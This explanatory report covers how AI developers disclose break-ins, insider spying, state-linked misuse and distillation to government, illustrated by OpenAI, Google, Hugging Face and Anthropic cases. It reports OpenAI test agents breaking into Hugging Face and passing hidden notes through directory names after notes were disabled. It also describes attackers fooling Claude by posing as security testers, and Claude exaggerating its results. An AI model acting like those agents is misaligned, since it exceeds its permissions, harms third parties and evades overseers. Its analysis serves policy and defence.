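# How AI Developers Report Intrusions and State-Actor Activity to Government

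## What do AI developers have to report, and to whom?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Foreign governments and foreign rivals would like to have their research plans, training methods and, above all, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The models on public sale are also useful to spies, who can use them to find security holes as programmers do. So a developer sometimes learns before any government does that a foreign state, or someone who may be acting for one, has broken into its systems, recruited one of its staff, misused its models or copied them.

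An AI developer that learns of an intrusion or state-actor activity can largely decide for itself what to do with that information. A few U.S. states require large developers to report certain serious incidents, and older data-breach rules cover some others. In other cases, a developer can call the FBI, brief an intelligence agency, tell Congress, publish a blog post or keep quiet.

### Four kinds of event

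The most familiar case is a break-in by outsiders. An intrusion is unauthorised access, attempted or successful, to a developer's own systems, premises or staff communications, such as the 2023 episode in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging. The victim can check its own logs to see which account logged in, from what network address, and which files it opened, but identifying the intruder is much harder. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reported that Fireworks, which supplies AI infrastructure, suffered two breaches in October 2026 and had to hire outside investigators, who traced the first to a known criminal gang. The second came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, so the evidence began on the provider's computers. The thieves in both cases were after money. If a state had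 been responsible, an intelligence agency intercepting its communications might have learned which ministry or laboratory received the files, but Fireworks and its investigators would have had little chance of doing so.

An employee who spies on their company doesn't need to break in, because they already have access to its systems. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with two firms in China. In such cases, the employer can check downloads, door-badge records and messages on work devices, but not a private bank account or a personal phone, which the FBI can check with a court order. Only the foreign intelligence service may know whether it recruited the employee or the employee simply hoped to get rich.

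In state-linked account abuse, people working for or with a government open accounts, ordinary or fraudulent, and use the model as any customer would, without breaking into anything the developer owns. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company called Chinese state-sponsored, using its model Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations. The developer can see unusually well what the attackers are doing in these cases, because they type their intentions into its product, but it can't see what they do elsewhere. Anthropic noted that it could see only the use of Claude, which leaves out what the group did with other tools, who gave the orders and what happened to the stolen data.

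A model can also be copied through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely and openly use distillation, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. In adversarial distillation, someone collects a model's outputs on a large scale, without the developer's permission, to train a competitor. The weights never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

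Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked out who can see what in such a campaign. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), they sort the evidence into four groups:

- prompts, meaning what the customer asks for and what the model returns;
- identity, such as email address, payment card and the age of the account;
- network traces, such as where a request comes from and whether that fits the registered address;
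- behaviour over time, such as sheer volume, near-identical requests from many accounts, or a sudden switch to a new model on the day of its release.

A developer sees nearly all of this when customers come to it directly, but many use an intermediary. A request to Claude through Amazon's cloud goes to Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Other traffic arrives through resellers called transfer stations, which sell access on purchased or fake credentials and mix a copying campaign with ordinary coding and translation work. The developer or the cloud company can still read these prompts but can't tell who is behind them. CNAS wants the NSA to tell companies which organisations and state ties lie behind anonymous credentials, and how campaigns against several companies are connected. The government can't see the prompts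 unless a company shares them.

Separate, voluntary guidance covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the signals-intelligence agency NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA, issued it in October 2026 as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's current term for advanced AI. It distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. If an adversary planted the instruction, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat the case as an attack. This distinction is sensible in principle, but a developer may need days to find out whether an adversary was behind an agent's strange behaviour.

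### Who can receive a report

No single federal office receives all of these reports. Jason Healey argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. The possible recipients serve quite different purposes.

- The FBI investigates crimes and hunts foreign spies inside the United States. It can obtain warrants, interview suspects and take a case to prosecutors. Its standard instructions, as they appear in the American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), are to contact the Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office and to give the date, time and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment involved and a contact person. That suits a hospital with a hacked server. A developer with ten thousand suspicious accounts would have to improvise.
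- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, arrests nobody. Its value lies in seeing many reports at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) lists what the government can do with them: warn similar organisations, direct help to victims and estimate the damage. In November 2026 the agency changed its incident form so that analysts could spot attacks that might be linked and decide which reports to read first, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*.
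- The NSA, the National Security Agency, collects foreign communications, so it is the likeliest to know who gave an order. It has a unit for AI security which, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, works with industry from inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The unit's formal remit is AI in national security systems and among defence contractors, which covers some of what frontier developers do and not all of it.
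- The Commerce Department's AI centre, part of NIST, is the one whose name sounds right. The official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's main point of contact for testing and research. Its listed tasks are evaluations, standards and voluntary agreements with developers; taking reports of break-ins is not among them. A company that confides in the centre anyway should know that the White House recently asked some of its officials to report informally to one of the president's offices, as the Associated Press found in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).
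- Congressional committees can call witnesses, demand documents, publish findings and write laws. The House committee on competition with China, for example, found that large transfer stations route traffic over the networks of two Chinese state-linked telecom carriers. A committee can't trace a hacker or block an account.
- State regulators mostly receive what a statute obliges a company to send. In California the Office of Emergency Services takes in the reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that fails to file.
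- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre belongs to the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. It gives victims technical help and warns others, and it has no power to fine anyone.

A developer with one bad week might reasonably contact four of these, each for a different reason.

### Referral, notice, testimony, publication

The form of a disclosure affects who controls its contents and who sees it. A referral is a private report of a specific case to an agency. The company chooses the agency, the timing and the contents, and outsiders normally never learn of it. For a legally required notice, a statute sets the recipient, the deadline and the minimum contents. Testimony goes to a committee, usually in public. The members choose the questions, and a witness who knowingly lies to them commits a crime. A company chooses the timing and contents of a public report, including what to leave out.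 Anyone can read the report, including the attackers, who may learn how the company caught them.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, made a related distinction in slides for a federal workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines incident reporting as formal, one-way disclosure from a company to an authority within a set time after the event, and information sharing as a continuous, two-way exchange. The Forum does information sharing and takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also warned officials not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This is a fair worry, because an engineer who passes on a tip would not want to start a legal deadline by doing so.

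Developers often report one event in several of these forms. During its 2025 investigation, Anthropic banned accounts, warned affected organisations and coordinated with authorities over about ten days. It published its account in November, about two months after first detecting the activity. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA likewise treats contacting affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate steps. What a developer tells each audience should be consistent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in 2027. It advises AI companies to review their past dealings with government now and to check that any voluntary commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

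### Who did it, and how sure is anyone?

Indicators and attribution are easily confused in these reports. An indicator is a technical trace, such as a network address or a file signature, that lets others recognise the same attacker. Attribution is a judgement about who that attacker is. A company can act on an indicator, for example by blocking an address, without knowing who is responsible. Indicators are also easier to share. CNAS suggests that developers exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, which are short fingerprints that would reveal when two companies had received the same prompt without either showing the other its customers' text. Addresses are less useful against copying, because transfer stations replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blocklist.

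Attribution should come with a statement of confidence. American intelligence analysts rate their confidence as low, moderate or high based on the quality of the evidence. High confidence means good information, usually from several independent sources, while low confidence means the information is thin or doubtful. Analysts express probability in separate terms, such as "likely", which the intelligence community's drafting rules define as roughly 55 to 80 percent. Companies use the same words but aren't bound by these rules. Anthropic's full report on the 2025 campaign calls the group Chinese state-sponsored without giving a confidence level or the grounds for the label. The company's shorter public announcement claimed high confidence but didn't lay out the evidence either. The attribution may well be right, but outsiders have no way to check it.

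The labels mean different things. "Based in China" describes location, which company records or network traces can support. "State-linked" means there is some tie to a government, which could be anything from a contract to a chain of command. "State-sponsored" means the government backs the activity with money, protection or orders, and a developer's logs rarely contain evidence of this. Officials also use looser terms. When the NSA (2026) joined an August warning about a hacking group known as QTFY, the agencies called the group "China-linked", which could mean a link to the country or to its government.

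Some press reports on the copying of American AI models have attributed more to the Chinese government than US officials did. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of industrial-scale distillation. The title of their document, as the NSA announced it, refers to "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought Beijing was likely aware. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* paraphrases them as saying that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Both headlines nevertheless blame China itself. Similarly, in April a White House memo blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", while Axios' *U.S. accuses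 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors".

Some analysts would say the distinction matters less than it seems, because Chinese law obliges every organisation to cooperate with the security services. CNAS uses that point to argue that prompts passing through Chinese carriers reach entities answerable to the Communist Party. But a duty to hand over information on request doesn't show that anyone requested it. CNAS also sees possible coordination in the similar methods three companies used in their campaigns against Claude. Three customers of the same resellers would look much alike too, and CNAS's own research describes a mature market of such resellers with a broad clientele. A developer probably can't settle this sort of question, though an intelligence agency might.

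### What the public record leaves out

Counts of these events depend on what companies and governments choose to publish, and private referrals rarely become public. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had notified "relevant authorities" but did not name them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced what it called an unprecedented cyber incident, which did not involve a foreign state. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. Agencies have legitimate reasons for silence, such as an open investigation or a source to protect. A developer with no public reports may therefore have had no incidents, failed to detect them, or reported them privately to the FBI.

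The published cases are therefore a minimum count and a skewed sample. CNAS notes that the known figures for distillation cover only campaigns that developers both detected and disclosed. Companies also have more reason to write up an attack they stopped than one that succeeded, so the published cases probably make their defences look better than they are. Some activity may also be counted twice. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appear in the developers' own accusations of early 2026 and again in the agencies' September advisory, which may partly cover the same activity, reported first by the victim and later by the government it had told.

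## Which break-ins and spying cases did developers report?

A few break-ins and spying cases at AI companies are public in enough detail to compare what the intruder took, whom the company told, when, and what reason it gave. Most of them involved OpenAI. Spies and hackers may target OpenAI more often, but its cases may also be more likely to become public, because it is the best-known of these companies and its staff talk to reporters.

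### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, and stole details of it. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they didn't tell the FBI or the public. The New York Times reported the break-in about fifteen months later, citing two people familiar with it.

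According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, which summarises the Times report, the executives didn't tell the public because the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners. They didn't call law enforcement because they believed the hacker was acting alone, knew of no link to a foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security. When the story came out, a spokesperson said only that OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem and was still investing in security. No AI law required a report in 2023, and today's state laws probably wouldn't require one for this break-in either.

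The first reason follows the logic of data-breach rules, which exist to protect people whose personal details a company holds. By that standard, the theft of a list of email addresses is serious but the theft of a discussion about how to train a better model is not, even though a foreign laboratory would value the discussion more.

Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, reports that the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo. He argued that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. The company told the Times that it did not fire him over the memo, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that the stated reason was leaking information to journalists.

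Aschenbrenner gave a different version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said OpenAI formally warned him over the memo and later cited it as the reason for firing him instead of warning him again. He described the supposed leak as a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. The accounts also differ on the order of events. OpenAI told the Times that it had dealt with the forum break-in, and informed the board, before Aschenbrenner joined. He told Patel that a major security incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo, and that he then shared the memo with board members. If both are right, there was a second incident, but one of them may have the dates wrong. Either way, the board heard about the company's security from an employee as well as from its executives, and the employee says the executives were unhappy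 about it.

### The Google engineer, 2022 to 2026

Google reported Linwei Ding to the FBI, but it took the company about a year and a half to notice that there was something to report. Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 by pasting their contents into the Notes app on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Using Notes helped the uploads escape detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single supercomputer, and none of the charges concerned model weights.

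In early December 2023, Google caught a smaller batch of uploads by Ding, one of its engineers. Ding told the company's investigator that the files were meant as a record of work done at Google, and signed a statement that they had been deleted. Google apparently accepted this. It cut off Ding's access and searched the older logs only after learning, near the end of the month, that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. The search found more than 500 uploaded files. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

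The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing. Google said it "quickly referred the case to law enforcement" after its own investigation. "Quickly" is fair if the time is counted from late December. The public learned of the case in March 2024, when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

The first indictment charged Ding only with theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors added economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Part of their evidence was Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven for each offence. The verdict establishes that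 Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state, but not that anyone in Beijing gave an order. Evidence of that intention came out a year or more after the referral, mostly from material that Google could not have obtained by itself.

### The phishing of OpenAI's staff, 2024

In 2024, attackers posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem emailed several OpenAI employees. The attached file would have shown a harmless-looking list of error messages while it secretly installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. OpenAI said the attack failed and that its filters stopped the emails before they reached any corporate inbox. The attackers had also written to personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't cover.

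OpenAI disclosed an email campaign against it in an October 2024 threat report and blamed SweetSpecter, a group it described as a suspected China-based adversary. It did not go as far as blaming the Chinese government. Proofpoint, an email security company, had described what looks like the same campaign in May 2024, without naming the organisation targeted. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, and said it couldn't tie the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence.

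The report thanked industry partners, but no government agency, for help in spotting the emails. An outside company therefore probably saw part of this attack before the victim understood it, which is a reason to share indicators early. OpenAI also found that the group had been using ChatGPT accounts to research software vulnerabilities and debug code, and banned those accounts.

OpenAI disclosed a failed attack by suspected foreign hackers within months, but the public learned from a newspaper about a successful break-in in 2023 by someone the company believed was a private individual. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they gave the public a flattering picture of OpenAI's security.

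### The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The dataset exploited two flaws in the way the site processes data. This let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines, collect passwords for its cloud systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company noticed early the following week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By then the company had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data.

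The attack log held more than 17,000 events, too many and too fast for a human to have typed, so Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was doing the work. It didn't know which model powered the agent or who was responsible. Commercial models refused to help analyse the log because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. On these facts, a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang would have been a reasonable suspect. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made a better guess, that a frontier lab was responsible, because the agent was so sophisticated, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

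On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, without anyone telling them to. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) gives the background, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference in August. Researchers had set the models tasks that should have been impossible inside the test environment. Working as a group of agents, the models left one another notes about weaknesses they had found. OpenAI disabled the notes after an internal security incident on 4 July, but the agents went on communicating through directory names. They broke into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure and then, on 9 July, into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help with the tasks.

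OpenAI seems not to have known that its models had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, which allowed OpenAI to match the two sets of events. The case is a problem for the view that a victim should identify its attacker before deciding whether to tell anyone. Hugging Face couldn't have identified the attacker alone, and OpenAI, which had the other half of the evidence, didn't know there was an attack to trace. If Hugging Face had treated the limited theft of internal datasets as a private matter, both companies might have taken much longer to learn that OpenAI's models were responsible.

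Hugging Face had also told law enforcement and data protection authorities about an earlier breach, in 2024, in which intruders may have reached users' stored access keys, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. Part of that report may have been compulsory because the breach may have exposed customers' secrets.

OpenAI's dealings with the authorities in July 2026 are less clear. Forlini mentions a public admission, the conference talk and a promised written analysis, but no report to law enforcement. Alabama and other states sent the company a joint letter demanding transparency, and in August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. No foreign state was involved, but nobody outside OpenAI could have been sure of that before 21 July.

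### The recorder in the conference room, autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI security team that looks for hidden surveillance equipment searched a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research, product plans and the company's dealings with government, among other things. The team found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television and covered with a bit of toilet paper.

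This time OpenAI went to the FBI. It said that it used its own models to study the device and to identify an employee, an engineer of Saudi nationality, as the person who had planted it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed firing the engineer to avoid disturbing the investigation. Meanwhile, it suspended the engineer's network access, took back company equipment and restricted access to parts of the office. On 5 October, a newly installed camera filmed the engineer looking behind the television for the recorder, which was no longer there. Forlini calls this visit a continued breakdown in security, which it may have been, but it also gave the FBI useful video. The engineer was arrested and fired on 9 October.

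The public learned of the case on 13 October. The criminal complaint didn't name the company, but OpenAI confirmed that it was the one involved and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). That list didn't include conversations, which a listening device would pick up. OpenAI also said that the engineer had planted the device a few days before the company found it.

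Prosecutors have since described more than OpenAI did in its October statement. They say the engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of them touching on possible trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. They also allege that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI's statement may still have been honest, because the company could inspect its own network and the laptop it had issued but needed the FBI to examine a computer it didn't own.

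Prosecutors have alleged ties to the Saudi state, but they haven't charged the engineer with spying for it. The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Saudi material comes from arguments about bail:

- Prosecutors say that the engineer exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting for a new AI project in the kingdom, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).
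- The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the entire bail bond, whatever the amount.
- A Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the country after the arrest, prosecutors allege in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

None of this shows that Saudi Arabia ordered the recordings. Recruiting an engineer for a job is legal, and governments do help citizens who are arrested abroad, though they seldom offer unlimited money. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept the engineer in custody as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence says prosecutors admitted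 to finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors say their investigation isn't over.

Federal prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the engineer's release. The engineer was free on bond when the motion came up for a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and the engineer is presumed innocent.

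In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, made before its shares went on sale in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It added that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Risk warnings like these protect a company from shareholder lawsuits and tend to be general, but here Anthropic disclosed that attempts had already happened. In the quoted sentence, it doesn't say how often, whether any applicant got the job, or who they were. North Korea has sent many workers into remote technology jobs under false names, mainly to earn money, so a fake applicant may not be after model weights. A name and a video recording of the interview would be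 more useful to the FBI than the filing, and Anthropic may well have supplied them privately.

### Could OpenAI have known who the 2023 hacker was?

The dates at which each company called the authorities differ a good deal.

| Case | Company noticed | Law enforcement told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum | By April 2023 | No | July 2024, by the New York Times |
| Google engineer | December 2023 | By early January 2024 | March 2024, by prosecutors |
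| Phishing of OpenAI staff | 2024 | No referral announced | October 2024, by OpenAI |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Mid-July 2026 | By 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI recorder | 30 September 2026 | Before the arrest on 9 October 2026 | 13 October 2026, by the FBI and OpenAI |

In 2026 OpenAI called the FBI about a recorder hidden behind a television before anyone had publicly alleged a link to Saudi Arabia. In 2023 it had not called about an incident because it knew of no foreign link. Part of the difference is surely that a bug with an identifiable culprit is an easy crime to report. OpenAI has also brought in people whose careers taught them whom to call and not to find the call alarming. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security, and its board now includes Paul Nakasone, a former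 head of the NSA.

OpenAI said it knew of no connection between the 2023 hacker and a foreign government. It then acted as though there was none, which is the weak step. A company can trace a login to an address, and sometimes to a person, but it can't check a hacker's or an employee's bank account for payments from a government. States know this and hire private hackers. Russian intelligence officers who had exploited a huge breach of Yahoo also wanted their targets' accounts at other email providers, mostly Google, and according to the US Justice Department they paid a young man living in Canada to get into them. Google's engineers could have identified this man and concluded, correctly, that he was a private individual, without learning who was paying him.

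OpenAI's judgment may have been reasonable, since it may have had better evidence than it has published. If the hacker had written in to boast or ask for a reward, for example, a lone amateur would have been a sensible guess. Most hackers don't work for governments, and if every company reported every break-in, the FBI would have to ignore most of the reports. The FBI also can't always determine whether a government was involved. In the recorder case, it has had the suspect's computer and messages for weeks, and the judge still did not see it as a spying case.

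But these arguments only address how likely it was that a foreign state was involved, and a company doesn't need to think that likely to report a break-in. Even if OpenAI was 95 percent sure that the hacker was acting alone, that left a 5 percent chance that a foreign government was reading its engineers' discussions of unreleased technology, which is a large risk to leave unchecked. A company can sometimes establish that a state was involved, if the attacker is careless, but it can hardly ever rule that out from its own logs. The FBI might well have agreed with OpenAI about the 2023 hacker, but it could first have compared the hacker's addresses and account names with those in its other cases, and asked the intelligence agencies to do the same.

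## What have developers reported about state-linked users?

OpenAI could say little about its 2023 intruder, but developers have much better evidence when a government's hackers use the developers' own models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all published reports on state-linked account abuse. One of the most detailed is about an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, and it covers most of what a company does between noticing a suspicious account and telling the public.

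### Detection and investigation

The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on its own. They built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to several copies of the model at once, so that no single job looked especially suspicious. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, as such firms routinely do. Anthropic says this fooled the model for long enough to start the campaign, but the attacks were so sustained that they were eventually detected.

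Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, seems to have later told Congress that the company caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. His sentence is garbled in the official transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days working out whom the group had attacked and how badly, using Claude to help read the data. They found roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They confirmed a handful of break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gave 30 as the number of organisations breached, rather than the number targeted.

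Confirming a break-in probably took some care, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A developer can see in its logs that the model reported a success, but may need the victim to check whether the success was real.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company based the estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The percentage doesn't seem to include the work of building the attackers' software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that humans did it. Klein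 also estimated that the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. His estimate is more useful than the percentage because it compares the campaign with one run without AI.

### Bans, warnings and referral

Anthropic banned accounts as it found them instead of waiting until it had found them all. This limits the damage but also alerts the attackers. Anthropic could hardly have waited, because attacks were under way against some thirty organisations. OpenAI made the opposite choice in the recorder case, when it delayed firing the suspect.

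Banning a group stops it from using the model but doesn't end its access to victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed this access to other teams, who could continue without Claude. A warning helps those victims more than the ban does. Anthropic wrote that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but did not specify whether this meant all thirty targets or only the handful that the group got into.

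In later cases, bans alone achieved little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a service that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic blocked the service in May 2026, but its operator returned within days. In another case, a consultant used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local computers with local AI models, so the company had no control over it.

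Anthropic's report on the 2025 case describes its dealings with government in two short phrases. The company didn't name the authorities, identify a country, give a date or describe what it handed over. It may have telephoned the FBI with a summary, or it may have delivered the accounts' payment details, network addresses and prompts, which would raise questions about the limits on sharing user data. Some of the authorities may not have been American, since Graham's written testimony describes the targets as belonging to foreign governments and global companies.

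Some of this silence is probably reasonable. An agency may have asked for it, and a foreign ministry that has just lost its files won't want an American company to announce it. But publishing the date of the first call and the type of agency would have revealed very little, and it would have let outsiders judge whether the government heard early enough to help anyone.

### Why Anthropic blamed China

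The report didn't give the grounds for the attribution, but Klein described some of them in an interview with CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said the group worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop work for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence but wouldn't disclose it.

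The overlap with known groups is the strongest of these points, if it holds up, but Klein didn't name the groups. The office hours suggest salaried employees on a Chinese work calendar, which would fit a private contractor as well as a ministry. SC Media noted that no intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

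Anthropic had also stressed how professional and well resourced the operation was. But by September 2026 it was warning that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because AI gives small groups the abilities of large ones. One case it reported that month was an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations, which an analyst in 2024 might have attributed to a state agency. The operators were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

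Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt with CyberScoop, asking why a Chinese state group would use an American model, whose owner was likely to catch it, when it could have used a private one. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. Later evidence makes their choice look less strange, because officials seem to choose the tool that writes best before they consider secrecy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish status reports on secret operations. The same status reports described colleagues using Chinese models on their own computers.

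### The missing indicators

Anthropic published its account on 13 November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack*, 2025). Security specialists quickly complained that it contained no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

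*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the practical objection most clearly. Anthropic gave readers no details of the attackers' tools or computers to compare with their own logs. An organisation that finds the same tools on its network, or connections from the same computers, can infer that the same group attacked it. CISA and its foreign partners had recently published such details about another Chinese espionage campaign.

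Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop.

This answer deals with part of the complaint. Beaumont had also said that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. If so, a competent security team could have caught the group without a list from Anthropic. Private sharing also reaches the large technology firms that can protect many customers at once.

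But chemical companies were among the targets, and a mid-sized one without an agreement gets nothing. There may also have been victims that Anthropic never knew about and couldn't warn. Such victims find out mainly through published indicators. The usual reason for secrecy, that publication alerts the attackers, was weak by November because Anthropic had banned their accounts two months earlier.

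Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks the AI had actually sped up, where it had failed and how often humans had to step in. Other critics doubted that AI agents could carry out multi-step attacks without human help, but in September 2026 Anthropic described criminals and a lone political activist running largely automated attacks on many victims at once.

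### What Anthropic told Congress

Within two weeks of Anthropic publishing its report on the campaign, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to the company and invited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee drew its description of the campaign from that report. Graham appeared in Amodei's place on 17 December.

Graham's opening statement described Anthropic's response as account bans, stronger safeguards, "entity notifications, authority coordination, and indicator sharing with partners". It lists coordination with authorities separately from indicator sharing, so it isn't clear whether any government received the indicators. Klein's earlier list of recipients didn't mention government either, though Anthropic may count agencies among its partners.

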